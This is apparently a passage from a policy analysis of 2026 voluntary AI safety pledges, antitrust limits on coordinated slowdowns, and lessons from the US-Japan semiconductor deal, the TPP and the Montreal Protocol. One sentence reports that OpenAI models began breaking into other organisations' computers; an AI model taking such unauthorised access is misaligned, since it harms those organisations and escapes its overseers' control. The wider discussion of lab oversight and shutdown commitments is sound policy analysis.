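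Two days later, Sacks complained that the labs seemed to be bargaining over safety, which he considered their basic duty, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview. He would accept some transparency and audit standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent. His position overlaps with Amodei's plan more than the tone of the exchange suggests.

Sam Altman of OpenAI partly accepted the challenge. He promised to admit evaluators and said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

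On September 29 the two labs joined Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A lab should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

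The accord sets no limit on the pace of training and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI launched a large set of products meant to make AI more independent, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

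In November Amodei asked for a law based on five principles, among them embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He ruled out a complete pause and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. So the labs responded to Sacks, most visibly on oversight. But neither the accord nor the promise to admit evaluators lets an outsider tell whether a lab is moving more slowly than it otherwise would.

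### The Paris Call

On November 9, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft made promises directly to foreign governments by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The signing is the clearest example so far of companies committing themselves without their government.

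The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). The list remained open, and the copy in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The parties would have to agree on a single text if this were a treaty, because the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, and the Canadian copy does not.

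Developers who sign agree to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to build in a reliable way to shut down any model they control, including models still in training or used only in-house. This is the declaration's firmest promise, and it could matter in an emergency. The promise on outside testing is much weaker, because developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. On incidents, the signers recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

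All the declaration's signers commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In the United States, this commitment will have little effect on frontier models until national standards exist. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked force. It has no deadlines and no shared limit on risk.

Google, Meta and Nvidia are missing from both lists, as is Musk's xAI. All four had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

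| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, later | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The four absent companies evidently don't object to every pledge. They may have been unwilling to sign the Paris Call because the US government had not signed it, or because they disliked its references to national authorities. Only two of the four labs whose leaders endorsed a slowdown in September signed it. A foreign government that relied on it would have promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from the labs that could overtake them.

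### What the fifth lab gains

An example shows why the missing signatures matter. Suppose five labs split a $100 billion annual market equally, so each sells $20 billion a year. A lab that slows down works at half speed for a year and ends it six months behind any lab that kept going. Each month behind costs it 5% of its sales, so it loses 30%, or $6 billion a year, and the labs that kept going split those sales equally.

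| Labs that slow down | Yearly sales of each slower lab | Yearly sales of each lab that keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $20 billion |
| 1 | $14 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 2 | $14 billion | $24 billion |
| 3 | $14 billion | $29 billion |
| 4 | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | – |

If four labs slow down, the fifth more than doubles its sales. In this example a lab always sells more by carrying on, whatever the others do, and the reward is largest when everyone else has kept their promise. The last signature is therefore the hardest to get. (The figures are invented, but the pattern holds as long as customers move to better models and the labs that keep going win their business.)

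Companies have more than sales to lose. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If the head of a company worth that much thought carrying on added a 2% chance of a disaster that would destroy it, the expected loss would be $28 billion, more than the $24 billion of extra sales. Someone who put the chance at 1% would carry on. The lab that worries least is therefore the most likely to hold out, and pledges don't change its mind.

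The labs also hold unequal positions in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf doubts that companies under such pressure should police themselves. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position favors the leader, so a lab in fifth place has more reason to refuse than the table suggests.

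Embedded evaluators would help against a lab that promised to slow down and then cheated. If they exposed the cheating after one month and the other four labs returned to full speed, the cheater's lead would be two weeks and its gain would shrink from $24 billion a year to about $2 billion. Evaluators would not help against a lab that openly declined to join. The other four could make their slowdown conditional on the fifth lab slowing down too, which would remove its reward for refusing but let the least worried lab veto the agreement.

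A penalty could also change the fifth lab's decision, but voluntary pledges rarely have one. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company whose broken promises deceive consumers, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "where appropriate". California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, the fifth lab would earn that much in extra sales in about 22 minutes, and it could be fined for not slowing down only if its own framework required a slowdown.

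An industry's safety code can fail if breaking it carries no penalty. American chemical makers adopted a code called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members and found that members were improving more slowly. Some companies had probably joined more for the code's reputation than for its discipline. Leaders of AI companies have a similar motive to sign safety agreements. At the White House in September, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

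### Antitrust law

An agreement among the labs to slow down would solve their problem, but it may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic violation. Each lab may slow down by itself, and they may all lobby Congress together. They can probably also share safety tests and warn each other about attacks. The legal risk begins when they agree on a delay or a limit on computing power, because they would be promising not to compete.

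Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. An earlier case more closely resembles an agreement among AI labs to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled and agreed not to conspire in this way. The carmakers were accused of trying to avoid an expense, while AI labs would be trying to avoid a catastrophe, but a court might have trouble telling a pause for safety from an agreement that merely spares the labs from competing.

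In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) considered a way for labs to avoid bargaining with each other directly. Each would sign up with the same auditor and agree to pause if any lab's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. That would reduce contact between competitors, but it might not protect them in court. Judges have sometimes treated separate contracts with one middleman as a single conspiracy, if the competitors knew that each was signing because the others were.

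Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and has asked for an antitrust exemption for safety talks. Congress could grant one, and a president may be able to as well under the Defense Production Act. The act protects companies from antitrust suits when they join certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to develop AI more slowly.

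Trump's signature on the September accord does not amend the Sherman Act. If the companies moved from discussing safety standards at their regular meetings to setting a common timetable, a later administration could sue them, and so could customers, who can claim three times their losses. Sacks wanted the labs to slow down without asking the government for anything. Each lab can slow down alone, but it risks losing customers to the others. The labs would probably need help from the president or Congress to make a binding agreement with each other.

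### Rivals abroad

Even a perfect agreement among American labs would give them only limited time if foreign labs ignored it. Suppose all five labs in the example slow to half speed and the best Chinese lab is six months behind. It gains half a month on them every month, so it catches up after a year. With a three-month lead, they would have six months. Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and a gentler slowdown would indeed last longer. At 90% of full speed, a six-month lead would take five years to disappear, but the labs would also gain much less time for safety work each year.

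Companies in different countries can make a joint pledge more easily than their governments can make a treaty. Zhipu and OpenAI both signed the pledge in Seoul, and neither Washington nor Beijing had to ratify anything. But the Paris Call has no Chinese signers, and Amodei leaves negotiations with China to governments. Beijing may see little value in an American lab's pledge if the president can press the lab to break it, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic's limits on military use.

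## Whether division at home weakens or strengthens a negotiator: evidence from trade

A government whose companies disagree seems to be at a disadvantage abroad, because the other side may doubt that it can carry out what it signs. But opposition at home can also help a negotiator, who can cite it as a reason not to concede more. Researchers have tested both ideas mostly on trade talks, where governments have long bargained for industries that want different things.

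### How tied hands can win better terms

The classic argument that negotiators can gain by tying their own hands comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer can announce that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so his refusal is believable. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price.

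Schelling thought the American government could do something similar. If a president is free to accept any terms, other countries may hold out, expecting the president to concede rather than let the talks fail. But if Congress has set limits by law and will not meet again in time to change them, the president's negotiators can truthfully say they have nothing more to offer.

In the invented case of countries A and B, A's government wants a short delay in its next training runs and B wants a long one. If the two sides always settle halfway between their limits, opposition in A works like this:

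| Longest delay A can approve | Shortest delay B can approve | Possible deals | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4 months | 4 to 9 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 to 6 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 5 to 6 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | none | – |

When A's limit falls from 9 months to 6, A negotiates a delay six weeks shorter. When it falls to 2, A gets nothing. B can also bind itself, and if its legislators insist on at least 5 months, A loses a third of its gain.

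According to Schelling, the tactic works only if the other side can see the limit and believes in it, which is difficult if the demand or the final deal is secret. The third person must also be hard to reach, or the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, B could go directly to A's chipmaker and offer to buy more chips.

These conditions suit a country with one determined opponent better than a country whose companies disagree. If A's labs would accept 9 months and its chipmaker only 2, A's negotiator can cite the chipmaker's limit, but B's negotiator will want to know why the chipmaker's consent matters.

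### When nobody knows the limit

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this argument, and their results depend largely on who knows what the companies will accept. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguished two cases. If A's government knows what its companies will accept and only B is unsure, A can refuse to sign anything that would fail at home, so the constraint does not put ratification at risk, though it may or may not win A better terms. If A's own government is unsure, it may sign a deal that it cannot get approved. A government might reasonably run that risk, because its negotiators may still expect to do better on average than they would without the constraint.

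Two sensible governments can end up with a failed agreement. Suppose neither government knows whether A's limit is 5 months or 9, and each is equally likely. B will take no less than 4 months and values every extra month equally. If B asks for 5, it gains one month for certain. If it asks for 9, it has an even chance of gaining five, or 2.5 on average. B therefore asks for 9, as it would whenever it put the chance of the higher limit above one in five. A's government would rather have a 9-month deal than none, so it signs, and half the time the deal fails at home. If A's government had known that the limit was 5, it would have refused to sign for 9.

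*Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) concluded that incomplete information about what domestic groups want is crucial to explaining failed ratification. It also found that when both sides face constraints at home, they tend to reach fairly equal bargains. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) similarly showed that an advantage a leader has when only one country is constrained may disappear when both are.

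Elections add to the uncertainty. In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, Milner and Rosendorff (1997) modelled leaders who sign a trade agreement before an election and afterwards need approval from a legislature whose views they have to guess. In the model, some agreements fail solely because of this uncertainty, and a hostile legislature improves a leader's terms only if it is not too hostile.

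Other models are more favourable to Schelling. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, found that when the people who ratify also act strategically, ratification requirements consistently help negotiators, even in settings where earlier models found no effect. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, attributes bargainers' power to commit to what they would lose by backing down. By that reasoning, a company's loud objection does little to strengthen its government's bargaining position unless the government would lose something by ignoring the company.

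Evidence from negotiations is mixed. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collects eleven studies that, according to its publisher, show that bargains can fail when negotiators ignore domestic groups. In the concluding chapter, Evans reported that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, because they generally preferred to keep their freedom. The tactic seldom worked when they tried it, because foreign governments often knew enough about their domestic politics to discount claims that their hands were tied. By contrast, Meunier and two co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators.

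### The Semiconductor Agreement

The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan is an especially useful case because it set American chipmakers against the American companies that bought chips. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) gives a detailed history. Irwin was on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987.

Between early 1984 and mid-1985, the price of one common type of memory chip fell from $31 to $3, and most American companies that sold memory chips on the open market stopped making them. They blamed Japanese competitors for "dumping", or selling below a fair price, and for keeping American chips out of Japan. But IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made some chips for their own computers and bought many more, wanted chips to stay cheap.

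Both groups belonged to the Semiconductor Industry Association, so it asked only for what both could accept. In June 1985 it petitioned the government to open the Japanese market. Intel and AMD had wanted the petition to demand limits on Japanese imports if talks failed, but IBM and other large buyers had that demand removed. The association never filed a dumping complaint. Micron, a small Idaho chipmaker outside the association, filed one ten days after the petition, and three of the association's members later filed another. In December the Commerce Department opened a third case.

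These complaints tied the government's hands much as Schelling had described. Under American law, if officials found dumping and harm to an American industry, extra duties would follow automatically, and negotiators could not bargain them away. The Commerce Department's preliminary findings pointed to duties of up to 188% on some chips. The first of the last two rulings was due on July 30, 1986, and the two governments reached agreement shortly before midnight that day. The House had added to the pressure in May by voting 408 to 5 to recommend action against Japan if talks failed. In June an American negotiator said the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff, though Irwin considers it highly credible.

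Representatives of the American chip industry often waited in a room next to the talks to advise on what the industry could accept. The industry got most of what it wanted. The Commerce Department would set a minimum price for each Japanese company's chips in the United States, and Japan would monitor prices elsewhere. In a secret letter, Japan's government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

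Tied hands seem to have helped the United States here, but it also had other advantages. Japan depended on the American market, and the Reagan administration wanted a victory over Japan because of the trade deficit. The agreement also did not need a vote in Congress. The chipmakers' demands could therefore increase what Japan had to concede to get American consent, without any risk that the Senate would reject the finished deal.

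Japan also could not easily carry out the terms. Its trade ministry had no legal power to make companies cut production, though it could delay their export licences. Japanese chipmakers felt that the ministry had abandoned them, and at first many evaded its guidelines. One of the least cooperative companies was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American firm. Cheap chips also entered the United States through other countries. By one estimate, a buyer could save more than $40,000 on a car boot full of chips driven in from Canada or Mexico.

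In April 1987, less than a year after signing the agreement, the United States punished Japan for failing to comply by imposing 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on about $165 million of these goods were for the slow growth of foreign sales in Japan, and the rest were for dumping in third countries. The market-share promise was awkward to enforce because it was vague and made in a secret letter. The US government treated it as a commitment but could not produce the letter in public, and the Japanese government denied having guaranteed anything.

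Japanese companies followed the ministry's directions more closely after that, and by November the United States had lifted the tariffs related to dumping. Some ministry officials were reportedly pleased with the sanctions because they showed Japanese companies why they should obey. A foreign penalty thus partly remedied this involuntary defection by strengthening the government against its own firms.

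### What the computer makers did next

American computer makers had not believed the high duties threatened during the talks would lead to high prices. By late September 1986, the American price of the main memory chip had almost doubled. Prices soon came down but rose again in 1988, mainly because demand surged while Japanese companies held back production. Japanese chipmakers earned about $1.2 billion that year on one generation of memory chips. By one rough calculation, the agreement eliminated one American job in computers for every job it saved in memory chips.

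The losers took more than two years to organise. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project to oppose the agreement, which was due to expire in 1991. American trade negotiators were now getting opposite advice from two powerful industries, and they told the two groups to settle their differences.

In October 1990 the groups jointly proposed ending the price floors and keeping the 20% target, with an extra year to reach it. They could agree because they cared about different parts of the deal. High prices hurt computer makers, while the target did them little harm as long as any sanctions fell on other products. The new agreement of June 1991 followed their proposal closely, and the American deputy trade representative described most of the differences as technical. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2% in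 the last quarter of 1992.

The joint position made renewal easier, but Irwin concludes that the industry groups effectively had a veto over any agreement and that the government formed no view of its own about what would serve the economy as a whole.

A single company could use this power against the rest of its industry. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against South Korean chipmakers. The following January, South Korea offered to monitor its export prices, cut its chip tariff and buy measurably more American chips if Washington suspended the case. Micron objected because it expected protection from duties of as much as 87%. Its objection amounted to a veto mainly because the Commerce Department chose to follow its wishes. The final duties ranged from 0.74% to 7.19%, so Micron had given up a better deal for all American chipmakers in return for very little protection.

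In a comment published with Irwin's chapter, Andrew Dick thought the chipmakers had been less successful than they seemed, because political opposition soon wrecked the price floors. He also pointed to the 52 research, technology and production agreements that American chip companies had with Japanese competitors during the talks, since such ties make a company less eager for a trade dispute.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

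The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a much larger agreement. The United States and eleven other countries, including Japan, Canada and Vietnam, signed it in February 2016. Unlike the semiconductor deal, it needed approval from both chambers of Congress. In June 2015 Congress had passed a "fast-track" law that allowed a yes-or-no vote without amendments, but the decisive House vote on that law was 218 to 208, so a switch of five members would have defeated it.

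The main business associations supported the agreement. Several industries nevertheless objected to particular parts:

- **Drug companies** wanted 12 years of protection for the test data behind biologic medicines, which come from living cells. American law gives them that, but the agreement required only eight years, or five with other measures.
- **Ford** wanted enforceable rules against countries that hold down their currencies to make their exports cheaper. The governments offered a separate declaration without penalties.
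- **Tobacco companies** could lose the right to sue governments over anti-smoking laws in international tribunals.
- **Banks and insurers** did not get the same protection as other companies against rules requiring them to store data locally.

The drug dispute is a fair test of Schelling's tactic. American negotiators could point to a law, a powerful industry and Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade and wanted 12 years of protection. The other governments still refused, partly because longer protection would raise the cost of medicines for their own voters and health services. Both sides faced limits at home on what they could concede, and the compromise left Hatch dissatisfied.

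The tobacco clause shows how a concession to one group can lose the support of another. Health campaigners wanted it, but Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a tobacco state, objected. As Senate majority leader, he could decide whether the agreement came to a vote. Negotiators could not easily resolve any of these complaints, since changing the text would have required the consent of eleven other countries.

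The agreement failed partly because of companies, but labour unions and many Democrats also opposed it, and by the autumn of 2016 so did both main candidates for president. McConnell did not hold a vote, and Donald Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017. This closely resembled the situation in Milner and Rosendorff's model, where an election falls between signature and approval. Japan had already ratified the agreement, but without the United States it could not take effect in its original form.

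The other eleven countries signed a revised version in March 2018. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had asked for, including the protection for biologic medicines. Drug companies that had considered eight years of that protection too short got no guarantee of it from the agreement.

### Why firms in one industry lobby on opposite sides

*The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade* (Osgood 2017) studied industries' attitudes to fifteen American trade agreements and found that companies that gained from trade increasingly broke away from their industries to support agreements on their own. Most theories of trade politics had treated an industry as a unit, assuming, for example, that all steelmakers would want tariffs.

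Kim (2017), in *Political Cleavages within Industry*, explains how this happens. If several companies make identical steel bars, they all benefit when a foreign country cuts its tariff, so each would rather the others paid for the lobbying. A company whose product is hard to replace keeps most of the benefit, so it has good reason to lobby alone. Its competitors at home also have less to fear from imports, because their customers won't easily switch.

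Kim tested this with lobbying reports from publicly traded American manufacturers. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were distinctive, and distinctive products had lower tariffs. Much of the variation in American tariffs was within industries. *Lobbying for Globalization* reports that companies spend more on agreements that politicians are more likely to oppose. A company's lobbying spending can therefore reflect the strength of political opposition as well as how much the company stands to gain.

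Nvidia fits Kim's description fairly well. Its best chips are hard to replace, so it would keep much of the benefit if Washington let it sell more of them in China. It has led the campaign for those sales, while AMD has said less. But Kim's data cover tariffs on manufactured goods, and a lab that asks for a slowdown may have motives that tariff studies don't measure.

### From tariffs to training limits

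The trade cases suggest that opposition at home helps a negotiator when it is firm, visible and built into law. American chip policy may soon meet that description. If Congress passes the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, American negotiators can truthfully tell Beijing that those chips are unavailable for at least 18 months. That would help if Beijing were holding out for the chips but would sign without them. If Beijing would refuse, the ban would put the United States in the position of country A with a limit of 2 months.

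Opposition to a slowdown is much less definite. Amodei argues that American labs can slow down for longer only if China joins. This argument would be useful to a negotiator because it gives Beijing a reason to make a concession. But no law limits how long the labs can slow down without China, and the labs have not said how many months they could manage. The American government probably doesn't know what its companies would accept, and Iida expects signed agreements to fail when a government lacks that knowledge.

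A foreign government also cannot assume that chipmakers still have the veto they had in 1986. Chipmakers had a leading role in the dispute with Japan, but in the later trade war with China, Washington forced a reluctant industry into "someone else's fight", according to Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*. The export rules of November 2026 are further evidence of this change. Chipmakers can influence what the government offers but no longer write its demands.

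The semiconductor agreement is an optimistic comparison for AI at best. It raised prices by restricting supply, so many of the Japanese companies that complied made more money, whereas a lab that slows down would generally make less. The United States could also put a dollar figure on a missed sales target and impose tariffs to match, but if one country used a pause to build a much more capable model, a tariff would not restore the other country's position.

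The joint position of 1990 may be easier to copy. A president could tell Nvidia and the frontier labs to work out an agreement they can all accept, as trade officials told the chip and computer industries to do. That approach needs issues that matter a great deal to one side and little to the other. Placing outside evaluators in the labs might be one, since it would not directly reduce Nvidia's sales. A limit on computing power would be much harder to settle this way, because the labs would order fewer chips from Nvidia.

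## Which firms' support decides the outcome: evidence from ozone and climate

American officials renewed the semiconductor agreement in 1991 on terms that the chip and computer industries had worked out together. In 1988, the Senate had approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer without such a deal, when many companies that used the restricted chemicals had no plan to stop using them. But the largest producer of those chemicals had publicly supported a treaty, and it expected to sell the replacements. On climate change, several large companies dropped their opposition in the 1990s, but the United States still stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. An agreement may therefore depend more on support from the firms that can supply an alternative than on support from most of an industry.

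### Business conflict

The political scientist Robert Falkner has studied both negotiations. Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, starts from the fact that governments depend on companies for investment and new technology, which gives business a privileged position. If all companies wanted the same thing, they would be hard to resist. But environmental rules rarely affect them equally, and companies that lobby against each other weaken each other's influence. That leaves governments and campaigners more room to act. Falkner calls this business conflict and describes three common splits:

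- International companies often want one rule everywhere, especially if their foreign competitors face weaker rules. Companies that sell only at home have less reason to want a treaty.
- Companies with better technology may welcome a strict standard because it costs their competitors more to meet it.
- Companies along a supply chain can disagree. European supermarkets stopped selling genetically modified food to keep their customers' trust, against the wishes of the biotechnology firms that developed it.

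American AI companies are split in at least two of these ways. Nvidia and the labs it supplies disagree about a slowdown, and so do Meta and the labs ahead of it. Falkner warns, however, that a divided industry only makes a new policy possible. Governments still have to find enough support for it, and some companies' support matters more than others'.

### How the CFC industry split

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. American consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them. Europe's main producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate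 that American producers lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict other uses. To resist the proposal, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. Scientists were lowering their estimates of ozone loss, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the EPA never adopted the proposal. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while they could still buy CFCs.

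In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. On September 16, 1986, the Alliance dropped its total opposition to controls and accepted a global limit on the growth of production capacity. Ten days later DuPont publicly supported an international protocol to limit CFC emissions. It maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger and estimated that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive.

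Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits DuPont with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front. This seems slightly too strong, since the Alliance announced its position first. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont had been privately winning over the Alliance's members and waited for the Alliance's announcement before making its own.

European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that let their output keep growing. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks. Britain, the most prominent European opponent of controls, lost some of its influence when its presidency of the European Community ended. Belgium, Denmark and West Germany, which all wanted controls, then took over negotiating for the Community.

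The American government was divided too. The chief American negotiator reported in a briefing memo, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), that the Interior Department and the White House science office opposed any cut beyond 20%. Reagan eventually overruled them.

On September 16, 1987, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then halved it by mid-1999, although the United States had asked for a 95% cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. It also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, with the threat of extending the restrictions to products made with CFCs. DuPont still did not accept that the cuts were necessary. A spokeswoman said substitutes were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much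 as CFCs.

The Senate approved the protocol on March 14, 1988. The vote was unanimous, according to Ronald Reagan's statement on ratifying the treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The next day, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. So when the Senate voted, DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted a limit on CFCs but had not yet agreed to stop making them.

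### Why DuPont changed its position

One explanation is that DuPont already had substitutes ready to sell. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so a treaty was largely in their interest. If so, the case is weak evidence about industries without alternatives.

In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. She compared these counts with those for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

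Patents rose gradually and were significantly higher only from 1989. Dugoua reasons that if DuPont and its competitors had been keeping inventions secret until they were sure of a treaty, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as countries signed, producing a single jump in 1987 or 1988. The gradual rise is good evidence that most of the development work came after the treaty. It is weaker evidence about what DuPont expected in 1986, because chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades and DuPont had published its own research on alternatives in 1980. The company knew roughly what it would sell but had not yet worked out how to make and use it on a large scale.

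DuPont also had a financial reason to switch. The two most common CFCs earned little, and the whole CFC business brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company expected the replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. At five times the price, DuPont could sell a third as much and still increase its revenue by two-thirds. Most customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. But they had no reason to pay more while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the replacements.

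Fear of American law explains the timing better. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA, and the settlement required the agency to propose a decision on further CFC controls by May 1987 and finalize it by November. Bills in Congress would have cut American use by up to 95% whatever other countries did. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution asking negotiators to obtain a prompt cut of at least half. Benedick called controls imposed by the United States alone "the worst possible outcome for U S industry and consumers". DuPont had already lost business to European firms because of the aerosol ban, and a treaty would at least restrict its competitors too.

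DuPont said that it had followed the science. That probably doesn't fully explain its position in 1986, when it still described the uncertainties as large and saw no immediate danger. It better explains the phase-out decision of March 1988, which DuPont announced within days of the panel's report. Even then, Maxwell and Briscoe point out, its managers knew that the findings would soon bring stricter rules, and they wanted the credit for moving first.

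These motives reinforced each other, but the threat of domestic law probably mattered most in 1986, because DuPont had known about the substitutes for years and had done little with them without that threat. This makes the company's influence harder to judge. If the United States was about to restrict CFCs anyway, DuPont's support was partly a result of political pressure for controls and only partly a cause of the treaty.

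Sunstein puts more weight on what the country stood to gain. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The country would have gained even by acting alone. With benefits that large, Congress might have acted over DuPont's objections, though perhaps later and with less success in persuading Europe.

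### What happened after Montreal

Supporting the treaty did not give DuPont control of what followed. Electronics companies, which used CFCs to clean circuit boards, had insisted they needed them. After the treaty, they found cleaning methods that used neither CFCs nor DuPont's substitutes. World consumption of the CFC they used most fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved much more slowly and mostly waited for the chemical companies to supply a replacement.

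Each success made the next restriction easier. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Dugoua argues that the modest cuts of 1987 led companies to do research, which lowered the expected cost of deeper cuts. A government may not have to wait for an alternative before it signs an agreement, provided companies believe the agreement will last.

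Users of CFCs could still delay the phase-out when they were not ready for it. DuPont, which had once resisted the phase-out, planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but about 140 million American cars needed them for their air conditioning. Carmakers complained, and the government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont later supported phasing out HFCs too. One of its managers explained in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that companies in this business profit when a product is new and again when it is about to leave the market. By February 2014 the old CFC lobby, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, also wanted the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs, according to *Alliance Supports Covering HFCs under Montreal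 Protocol* (ACHR News, 2014).

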